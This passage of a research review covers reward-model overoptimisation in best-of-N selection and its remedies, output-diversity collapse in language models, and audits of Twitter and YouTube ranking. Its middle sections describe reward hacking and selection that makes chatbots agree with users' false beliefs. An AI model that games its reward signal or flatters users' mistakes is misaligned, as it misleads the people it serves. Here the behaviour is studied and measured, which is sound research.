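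For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, their rule is that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

When K is less than log M, how hard the developer selects limits the gain, which grows with the square root of K, as in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curve. Once K passes log M, the data limit the gain, so selecting harder brings no further improvement and risks overoptimisation.

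M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. In Aouad and colleagues' simplified model, the quality of one response gives no information about the quality of another, so the data can't guide a choice among responses that were never compared. A selector can therefore do no better than find the best of those 2M, and the best of 2M draws from a normal distribution is at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. Only some of the responses suit any particular prompt, which lowers the limit further.

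Aouad and colleagues therefore advise keeping K close to log M. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so a developer who collects ten times as many relevant comparisons can sample roughly ten times as many candidates. The benefit is small, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by 40%, and another tenfold increase raises it by only 9%.

A developer can't use the rule to determine which N is safe. The upper limit assumes that the data are enough to identify the best of 2M responses, while the method that Aouad and colleagues prove will work ranks only about √(2M) of them. With 300,000 comparisons, those numbers are 600,000 and 775. The gains differ by a factor of only 1.4, so the theory gives a narrow range for quality but a very wide one for N.

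For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √log M when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. For the larger proxies, √log M had a clearer advantage over log M. There is good evidence that returns on data diminish very quickly, but the exact form of the curve is less certain. The pattern also held for the exponential weighting that reinforcement learning aims at, though Aouad and colleagues calculated this from stored responses without training a model.

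None of the test prompts appeared in the training data, so the proxies had to apply what they learned from some responses to quite different ones. The theory accounts for this only through one number, which describes how much prompts share suitable responses. The good fit makes the rule useful, but it doesn't confirm the theory's explanation of why the rule holds.

A gold model is also only a stand-in for people, and if it shares a proxy's errors, the test will place the peak too late. The test can also place the peak too early if the gold model has quirks that no user cares about and the proxy loses points for not copying them. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their design leaves out is the gap between the labels and what people really want, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

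### Mathematics problems with an answer key

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N and their pessimistic method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and graded the answers with an answer key, which doesn't share the reward model's biases. With OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the reward model's scores for the selected answers kept rising. The pessimistic method's accuracy rose and then levelled off.

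For Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, best-of-8,192 with the OASST reward model was 5.6% less accurate than a single response. The pessimistic method was 0.9% more accurate than a single response, with a margin of error about as large as the gain, so it prevented the loss in accuracy without clearly improving on a single response. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, best-of-8,192 improved accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. Replacing the reward model therefore improved accuracy much more than changing the selection rule did.

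On two other sets of questions, the pessimistic method was ahead more often, but again many of the differences were too small to be significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues used its best setting while fixing N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They suspect that marking answers only as right or wrong hides the method's advantage, since their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-N does nearly as well as possible in that case. They expect a bigger difference when answers are scored by degree, for example by also grading the reasoning.

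### Hedging: choosing less greedily

If the damage comes from relying too heavily on the highest score, a developer can rely on it less. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this hedging and studies two ways to do it. Soft best-of-N draws N responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ is zero, every response has an equal chance, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. Best-of-Poisson still returns the highest-scoring response but draws a random number of candidates each time. It very closely approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so a developer could use it to preview a trained model without training it.

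Both rules have a setting, which Khalaf and colleagues choose with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of responses with both a reward-model score and a true score. The algorithm converts each reward-model score to a percentile and measures how true quality varies with that percentile. It can then calculate the average true quality for any setting and find the setting at which that average stops rising. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for rules like best-of-N, true quality has at most one such turning point.

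Suppose that true quality equals the percentile, from 0 to 0.95, for the bottom 95% of responses, but is zero for the top 5%. The average quality of best-of-N is then

N / (N + 1) × 0.95^(N + 1)

which is 0.45 for a single response, 0.62 for N = 4 and only 0.39 for N = 16. HedgeTune would choose N = 4. Soft selection from a very large pool reaches 0.59 at its best setting. In this example softness has no advantage over a well-chosen N, but it would rescue a developer who had already committed to drawing a large number.

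Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar test on 60,000 responses to one prompt, with a scorer that was right except in the top 5%, where they reversed the relation between score and quality. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 labels from a gold model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where overoptimisation occurred, each of the rules could be tuned to avoid it. Where the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting ignored the proxy.

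The method adds almost no computation to each reply, but it needs a calibration sample with true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these scores from a stronger model that takes too much computation to run on every reply, which brings back the problem of using a model as the gold standard. They calibrate once, so the chosen setting may no longer be right if users begin to ask different kinds of question.

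*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found smaller benefits from soft selection in a test on robots, using models that turn images and instructions into actions. With 75 candidate actions at a time, no single softness setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every kind of scoring error. The paper calls soft selection a modest mitigation. A later method, Best-of-Tails, estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is and uses the estimate to choose between bolder and more pessimistic selection, according to *Whether or Where?* (2026).

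### Caution: marking down unfamiliar responses

Soft selection treats two responses with equal scores alike, even if one is ordinary and the other is like nothing the reward model has seen. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the score of the unfamiliar one. They first run the reward model on ordinary responses from the language model and record its internal activity at one layer. Next they train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce that activity from the text. The predictor does well on the kind of response it was trained on and badly on other kinds, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. When choosing a reply, the system ranks the candidates by

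reward-model score − λ × (prediction error)²

and returns the top one. This is pessimism applied to each response separately, whereas Huang and colleagues' method limits how far the whole distribution moves from the base model.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with the OASST reward model and a 3-billion-parameter language model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so its training data included neither the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500 nor the mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

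| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the combination had both the highest peak and nearly the smallest fall. On the two unfamiliar sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking response worked better. On BigBench-Hard, the response that the reward model scored highest among 512 was almost always wrong. The best value of λ therefore depends on how reliable the reward model is on the questions being asked, which a developer may not know for new kinds of prompt.

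The method adds moderate overhead. Training the predictor requires prompts and the language model's own responses but no human labels, and scoring each candidate takes two more passes through networks, which use roughly as much compute as the original scoring. A larger predictor reproduced the reward model's activity more accurately but selected worse answers, because it also predicted that activity well on unfamiliar responses. When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor to imitate a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

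In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The penalty also moved a short, correct solution to another problem from 976th to first. Only the correct solution gave its answer in the required format, so part of the improvement may come from choosing answers in that format, which would help less in open conversation.

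These results fit the idea that reward models fail on kinds of responses that nobody rated. But Yu and colleagues taught the predictor what is familiar using the language model's ordinary output as a substitute for the reward model's real training data. A language model's most typical answers may be right more often than its strange ones, regardless of which responses annotators saw. Training one predictor on the responses that annotators compared and another on responses they never saw would help separate these explanations.

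### Predicting when selection increases sycophancy

A fall in accuracy shows that selection went wrong, but not which trait of the responses it favoured. Shapira and colleagues tested a single trait, agreement with a user's mistake, and tried to predict whether selection would make it more or less common. They added a sign of what the user believed to factual questions with known answers. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and guesses that it can. In others, the user challenges the chatbot's previous answer and asks whether it is sure.

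In one experiment, a language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt under instructions to support the user's view and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Publicly available reward models then scored all 128. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer, and similar across reward models of various designs.

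Earlier evidence on flattery suggests that the reward models learned some of this preference from their training pairs, but the 30–40% figure comes from responses written to instructions. The instructions for the agreeing responses forbade any hint that the user might be wrong, and a chatbot that agrees without being told to may hedge more. The next test was more important because it used responses that an ordinary chat model wrote without those instructions. Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher on average, then ran best-of-N on the uninstructed responses.

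As N increased, the share of selected replies that agreed with the user's mistake rose where agreement had scored higher and fell where correction had scored higher. The researchers had measured this score gap on responses from a different language model, so it predicted the effect on text that wasn't used to measure it. In theory, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores could have made the prediction wrong at large N, but overall they didn't in this test.

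The same reward model can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others. Responses that corrected the user scored higher on most prompts, so the net effect depends on the size of each score gap and on how the chat model's responses already split between agreeing and correcting. If the model almost never agrees with a particular mistake, moderate selection has few agreeing responses to choose from. Over the full set of prompts, the chat model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. This is consistent with the theory, but comparing two finished models can't show that the score gap caused the difference.

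Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They haven't tested it, though they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and strong selection could favor responses that the detector misjudges, just as it favors responses that the reward model overrates.

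This is the closest laboratory match to a recommender that learns to show people what pleases them, because the researchers traced a particular bias in the score to a particular change in the output. But the users were sentence templates, so they couldn't come back more often when the chatbot agreed with them or ask different questions the next day, and no developer retrained a reward model on their reactions. The tests with gold models and mathematics problems also used fixed prompts and had no users.

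## Laboratory measurements of variety in language-model outputs

The tests of overoptimisation scored each selected reply separately. Separate scores can't reveal diversity collapse, because every reply in a set can be good even when they are all nearly the same. To measure variety, researchers need many replies and a rule for measuring how much any two differ.

### Counting phrases, meanings and answers

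The simplest measure counts distinct sequences of one to five words and adjusts for length, because longer texts repeat more. A second measure represents the meaning of each reply as a list of numbers, called an embedding. It averages 1 minus the similarity of the two embeddings over all pairs of replies, so identical replies score zero.

The third approach counts different answers and allows for how common each one is. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) calculate an effective number of answers by dividing 1 by the probability that two independent replies to the same prompt match. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 80% of its replies and to four other things in 5% each. Two replies match with probability 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65, so the model has about 1.5 effective answers, although it gives five different ones.

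Different measures of variety can move in opposite directions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open family of language models, through training. On prompts for stories, one version's phrase score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its wording became more varied but its stories became more alike, so anyone who counted only phrases would have concluded that training increased variety.

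Whether a loss of variety matters depends on the request. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight types and specify which differences a user would find meaningful in each. People who ask for the same sum should all get the same answer, and only the method might usefully vary. People who ask for a poem may want different themes, tones and structures, not just different vocabulary. On a contested question, giving everyone the same opinion leaves out views that many reasonable people hold.

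Jain and colleagues had 11 people judge whether 105 pairs of replies differed meaningfully, and compared the majority verdicts with automatic measures. The correlation was 0.63 for vocabulary, 0.78 for embeddings, and 0.90 to 0.94 for language models told which kind of difference to look for. The test was small, with 15 pairs for each of seven types of request, and GPT-4o wrote all the replies. Still, it suggests that embedding distance is a useful but imperfect guide to which replies people consider meaningfully different.

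### Separating selection from training

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of producing summaries of Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter model. The first was to fine-tune the model on example summaries. The second was to train a copy of the fine-tuned model further by reinforcement learning with a reward model. The third was to use the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model.

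One study measured variety on a single prompt by comparing 16 summaries of the same post and averaging the result over 500 posts. Reinforcement learning produced much less variety than fine-tuning, in both phrases and embeddings. The study also measured variety across prompts by comparing single summaries of different posts, and reinforcement learning lowered this only slightly. Best-of-16 was about as varied as fine-tuning across prompts, or more so. Since best-of-16 and reinforcement learning used the same reward model, the reward model alone can't explain the loss of variety under reinforcement learning.

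The best-of-16 result provides little evidence about diversity collapse, though, since summaries of different posts differ because the posts do. A chatbot developer also needs to know how much responses vary when many people send the same prompt, but the main single-prompt comparison covered only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kirk and colleagues also found no meaningful differences in variety on general instructions, perhaps because their measures were designed for short texts.

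Few recent studies measure variety under best-of-N itself. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) reports the ratio of distinct words to total words across all prompts for a model with 8 billion parameters. Best-of-2 raised the ratio from 0.100 to 0.103 with one method of marking the text as machine-written, and from 0.103 to 0.106 with another. However, best-of-2 can at most double a response's probability. The ratio also tends to be higher for shorter texts, so slightly shorter responses could produce the same increases.

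The paper adds that best-of-N reduces variety among the candidates for one prompt "by definition", which is true of a single batch because it has only one winner. But each request gets a fresh batch, so different users won't necessarily get similar winners. The mix of answers across users changes only if the scores favour some kinds of answer over others. At worst, when a model gives five kinds of answer equally often and the same kind always scores highest, best-of-16 cuts the effective number of answers from 5 to about 1.1. Researchers could find out where real reward models lie between no change and this extreme by running best-of-16 hundreds of times on the same prompt and comparing the winners with randomly chosen candidates.

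There is better evidence for the reverse effect, that a lack of variety makes repeated sampling less useful. According to *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025), adding different hints to a prompt improves best-of-N most when the hints are relevant but lead the model to different approaches. Hints that only rephrase the question give no gain. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on one attempt. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved accuracy by 15% for the model whose correct solutions were more varied, and by 7% for the other. Training that makes a model's outputs less varied may therefore reduce the benefit of selecting among them afterwards.

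### Similar replies from different companies' models

A user who switches to another company's chatbot may get much the same answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. The average embedding similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Replies from a single model were usually even more alike, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

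For scale, *Artificial Hivemind* notes that replies to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison exaggerates the convergence, because any two sensible replies to the same request will share a topic and a format. They found that replies to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

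Some of the effect remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of the original tests. Schaeffer and colleagues also classified 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 of the original models, and 90% compared time to a river. They dispute the original description of two main clusters because weaving, the supposed second cluster, accounted for only 3%.

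A river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might cluster around it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Other comparisons with people suggest a loss of variety. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which leading models produced significantly fewer distinct outputs than human writers. In 19 of 28 embedding-based tests in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), texts that people wrote with AI suggestions were significantly more alike than texts that people wrote alone.

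None of these comparisons shows that selection by a score caused the similarity. *Artificial Hivemind* suggests shared training data or training on other models' output as possible causes, but leaves the question open. Companies could also end up with similar chatbots if their reward models favour the same style.

### When raters disagree

*Artificial Hivemind* also tested six leading reward models on requests with many good answers. The researchers collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of replies. The reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less well when replies were similar in quality or when raters disagreed strongly.

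Part of this drop is a statistical effect that even a perfect scorer would show. Suppose individual ratings vary by 1 point around a reply's true average, so that the mean of 25 ratings has a random error of 0.2. If true quality has a spread of 0.5 points, a perfect scorer's correlation with the measured average is 0.93. If a researcher keeps only replies of similar quality, reducing the spread to 0.2, the correlation falls to 0.71. The reward models may still be less accurate on such replies, but the drop overstates the loss of accuracy.

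Optimising the score of a correctly fitted reward model can also distort a language model's outputs. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that the usual training objective greatly exaggerates majority preferences. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward lead of log(0.8 / 0.2) = log 4. Idealised reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of A by exp(lead / β), which is 4^(1/β). With β = 0.1, at the upper end of the values that developers commonly use, the odds become 4^10, or about a million to one, so the trained model gives A 99.9999% of the time.

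Best-of-N can also exaggerate a majority, but in a different way, because it uses only the order of the scores. The table shows the share of replies that give A, assuming that the two answers start out equally common, the reward model has learned the raters' split exactly, and all versions of an answer get the same score.

| Raters who prefer A | Reinforcement learning, β = 0.1 | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
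|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 94% | 99.998% |
| 60% | 98% | 94% | 99.998% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | 94% | 99.998% |

Even if the preference between two answers is only 51 to 49, best-of-16 would nearly eliminate the less popular one. In practice, the effect is weaker because different versions of an answer get different scores.

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty because it both keeps the trained model close to the starting model and preserves variety, so a developer can't adjust one without changing the other. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, splits the penalty and gives variety its own weight, α. In the example, the trained model's odds for A become 4^(1/α), so α = 1 reproduces the raters' 80/20 split.

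*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising the average reward drives the collapse, and that the KL penalty merely resists it. The two accounts are compatible. Without the penalty, the best strategy in the example would be to give A every time, so the penalty can't be the original cause of the collapse. But at the usual settings it is too weak to preserve a minority answer, and strengthening it also limits the improvements developers want.

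Real training doesn't always match the formula's predictions. A stronger KL penalty was meant to pull the model back towards a more varied one, but when Kirk and colleagues strengthened it, the variety of outputs for a single prompt fell.

In a test on chat data, a model trained on preference pairs in a standard way kept naming the doctor in its short stories Amelia. Soft Preference Learning gave more varied stories, with much less damage to fluency than making each word choice more random. Slocum and colleagues got the best results from settings between the usual objective and full proportionality. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in their dataset. Much of that disagreement was probably error, and following the majority helps to remove it. For example, if 80% of raters identify the right answer to a sum, the model should give that answer every time.

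### Which stage of training narrows the outputs

Language models usually go through several more stages of training after they learn to predict text. Karouzos and colleagues measured output variety in two versions of Olmo 3 after each of these stages. One version reasons at length before answering, and the other answers directly. The table gives the change in embedding variety for a single prompt, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the variety before these stages began.

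| Stage | Reasoning version | Direct version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Training on preference pairs | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Most of the loss came before preference training. Karouzos and colleagues link the steep early drop in the reasoning version to its example answers, which came from only two other language models. The direct version started from the fine-tuned reasoning version and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety when trained on examples from more sources. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, since the two versions also had different starting points.

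Selection could still have contributed to the narrowing at an earlier stage. The example answers came from models such as GPT-4, which their developers had already trained on human preferences. Fine-tuning on these answers may pass on the narrowing that preference training caused, a milder form of the collapse that theory predicts when models are retrained on selected outputs.

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the drop remained when the researchers looked only at correct solutions, so training had mainly removed wrong ones. But on a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained. The trade-off between quality and variety was clearest for stories. Automated judges preferred the trained models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories in a batch of 16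 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

Further fine-tuning can restore variety if developers have examples with the right variety. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models (2 to 4 billion parameters) on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this fine-tuning, for three of the four models, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models began with too much variety and others with too little, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level.

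They also prove that the model's and the population's matching probabilities can differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. A divergence of 0.01 would limit the difference to 0.1. In this theorem, variety follows from imitating people accurately, so the result is less useful to a developer who wants varied answers that are also better than the average person's.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at reply time can't solve the problem alone. Their main evidence is that turning off reasoning in the reasoning version didn't restore variety, but this doesn't test other changes. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded prompts, for example telling the model to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose. Under the two strongest rewordings, the most common idea appeared in about 35% of classifiable replies, down from 48%. The effective number of ideas rose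 from 3.3 to 4.0, but this could be chance, and about twice as many replies couldn't be classified.

### Diversity-aware reranking

Recommenders have a more direct remedy, which is to take variety into account when choosing what to show. Maximal marginal relevance, a method first developed for document search in the 1990s, fills a list one place at a time. For each remaining candidate, it calculates

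λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity to any item already chosen)

and adds the candidate with the highest result. The setting λ runs from 0 to 1, and a lower value gives variety more weight.

Suppose a film service has two places to fill and sets λ to 0.7. Nothing has been chosen yet, so the similarity term is zero and the most relevant film, a space thriller, takes first place. The system then compares the other two films with the thriller.

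| Film | Relevance | Similarity to the thriller | Score for second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space thriller | 0.90 | – | Already chosen |
| Its sequel | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.325 |
| Documentary about astronauts | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.7 × 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.39 |

The documentary takes second place, although the sequel is more relevant. With λ above about 0.76, the sequel would take second place instead. The most relevant film still comes first, so adding variety reduces relevance only in second place.

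A chatbot that returns one answer fills only the first place in a ranking, and the method does not change which candidate goes there. Applied to a single batch of candidates, the method therefore returns the same answer as best-of-N.

The simplest way around this is to list several options in one answer. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, suggest presenting a range of viewpoints for open-ended advice and brainstorming. A chatbot could use maximal marginal relevance to choose three gift ideas or three positions on a political question. This works less well for long stories, because few people want to read three of them.

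A system can also compare its candidates with earlier answers instead of with each other. *Lost in the Request* (2026) describes such a procedure for generating varied test requests for email assistants. A language model writes six versions of a request, automatic checks remove faulty ones, and the system keeps the version whose opening words it has used least often so far. A chatbot could do the same with the answers it has already given one user. To stop it from telling everyone the same joke, the developer would need a record of answers across users. In both cases, the system will sometimes choose an answer that the reward model scored lower than another candidate, and reranking can't add variety if the candidates all rephrase one idea.

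Halpern and colleagues train several reward models so that the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of annotators who prefer it. They then train a language model for each reward model. One option is to pick one of these language models at random for each request, which requires no record. In the 80/20 example, about a fifth of requests would go to a model that favours B. This preserves variety across users, though each user still sees only one answer.

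Random choice could also do harm when one of the answers is wrong. If a fifth of annotators believe a medical myth, a system that reproduces their disagreement will repeat the myth to many of its users. Jain and colleagues avoid this by having the language model classify each request first and seeking variety only where it is wanted. But if the model misclassifies a factual question as a matter of opinion, it could give a different answer each time.

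## Field experiments on deployed recommenders

Researchers can study how a learned ranking affects people by changing what users of a working product see. They can also record what two rankings would have shown the same person at the same moment and ask that person about each item. The second approach needs no help from the company and gives the most direct evidence on engagement proxies.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

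*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter's feed in February 2023. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited 806 American adults who said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each person installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their personalised feed while hiding the page from them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all 20 or so tweets, mixed in random order.

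The chronological feed controlled for people's choices about whom to follow. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in either feed, so only the difference between the feeds can reflect the algorithm's effect.

An earlier version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that 62% of the political tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies was also more common (46% compared with 38%). Participants judged the tweets themselves, and labels from GPT-4 led to similar conclusions. After reading the tweets the algorithm chose, participants felt somewhat worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

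Milli and colleagues expected the tweets the algorithm selected to make people happier and less angry, since companies test rankings partly by whether users come back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. They rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones overall, but its political choices 0.18 lower. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the platform. Engagement was therefore a weak proxy for what people wanted overall, and for political tweets, the feed that increased it matched users' stated preferences less well than a list of recent posts.

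The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit also compared whole feeds, and the personalised feed included posts from accounts that the user didn't follow. The comparison therefore can't show whether the angry posts appeared because of the ranker or because the candidate generator drew on a wider set of accounts.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026) came closer to isolating the ranker. In autumn 2024, the researchers collected feeds from 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and examined only posts from accounts each user followed. They used a language model to label the posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and compared these with the values users said they held. The values in the available posts had an average correlation of +0.30 with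 the user's own, while the values the feed amplified had a correlation of −0.15. The followed accounts therefore matched users' values fairly well, and the mismatch arose when the feed selected among their posts.

The correlation for amplified values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans. A proxy trained on everyone's behaviour can evidently work much worse for one group than for another.

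### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues used the ratings to build an alternative feed for each user. They gave each tweet a score of 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to see more. They then selected the user's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. The resulting feed contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political groups than the engagement-based feed.

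Almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets the reader disagreed with. The new feed had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much hostility towards the other side as before. A Democrat, for example, would have seen fewer Republicans attacking Democrats but about as many Democrats attacking Republicans. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side afterwards.

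Engagement ranking had been better at showing readers political tweets from the other side. These made up 11% of political tweets in the chronological feed and 16% in the algorithmic one, while the share from the reader's own side rose only from 48% to 50%. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) reached a conflicting result in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*. They estimated that Twitter amplified far-left accounts by 22% for the far-left users who followed them, but the estimate comes from 51 people and has a wide margin of error.

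Ranking by considered judgements instead of clicks can therefore show users less outrage but more content they agree with. This matters for language models because reward models are trained on considered judgements, and in laboratory tests some of them scored agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. The parallel is closest where users rate answers to their own questions, because a paid rater comparing answers to a stranger's question has less personal stake in being agreed with.

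This result may not generalise far. Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them. Readers might welcome polite posts from the other side, but the pool may have contained few. Many tweets also tied because there were only three possible ratings. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. They also cite a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion and found the opposite pattern. Engagement ranking favoured the user's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced that bias. On reflection, people may endorse their political loyalties but not their racial ones.

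### YouTube: from clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube has changed its proxy more than once, each time explaining what had been wrong with the old one. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), YouTube acknowledged that it had been suggesting videos by the number of clicks they received. It compared this to recommending a television programme because many people had briefly flipped to the channel. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a notice to video makers the same year, YouTube said the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and mentioned cleavage in thumbnails. The new system favoured videos that increased total viewing time, including whatever the viewer watched next. YouTube also gave commercial reasons for the change, which were that people still spent several hours a day watching television and that longer viewing meant more revenue.

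According to Businessworld's *YouTube's Cristos Goodrow on why views are a bad metric*, views fell by almost 20% in one day. Watch time then had its second-largest increase ever, and most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails started to disappear. The rise in watch time is weak evidence that viewers were better off, because the system now optimised watch time. The change in thumbnails is more informative, because it shows that video makers had been producing what the old proxy rewarded and adapted when it changed. A base model doesn't adapt to a new filter in this way unless its developers retrain it.

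Watch time had its own faults. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube's engineering head gives the example of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. A YouTube director quoted in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* describes viewers who keep watching for a payoff that never comes.

In response, the company surveys viewers, asking them to rate videos they have watched from one to five stars. It counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the video gets four or five. Most viewing never gets a rating, so engineers trained a model to predict the missing ones. They check its predictions against some real answers kept out of the training data.

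This is close to a reward model trained on users' own judgements, but the ratings come only from people who answer surveys. Testing the predictions on held-out answers doesn't solve this, because those answers come from survey-takers too. If busy viewers skip surveys and resent wasted time more than others do, the predictions could pass that test and still be too high for those viewers.

Some evidence suggests that survey signals work in live products, but it includes no figures. Milli and colleagues summarise a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms. The experts agreed that many platforms predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that doing so can make users more likely to stay. If that is right, stated preferences and the company's interests conflict less over months than over a single session. But the participants relied on inside knowledge of their products,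 and outsiders can't check how large the effects were or how many attempts failed.

Satisfaction also fails as a proxy for truth. YouTube notes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and science, it therefore uses a second scorer, whose scores override viewers' satisfaction. This scorer is trained on the judgements of human evaluators who follow written guidelines.

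### Facebook and posts near the permitted limit

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts likely to start conversations among friends and family, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Comments seem a better sign of value than clicks because they take more effort, although people also comment to object to a post.

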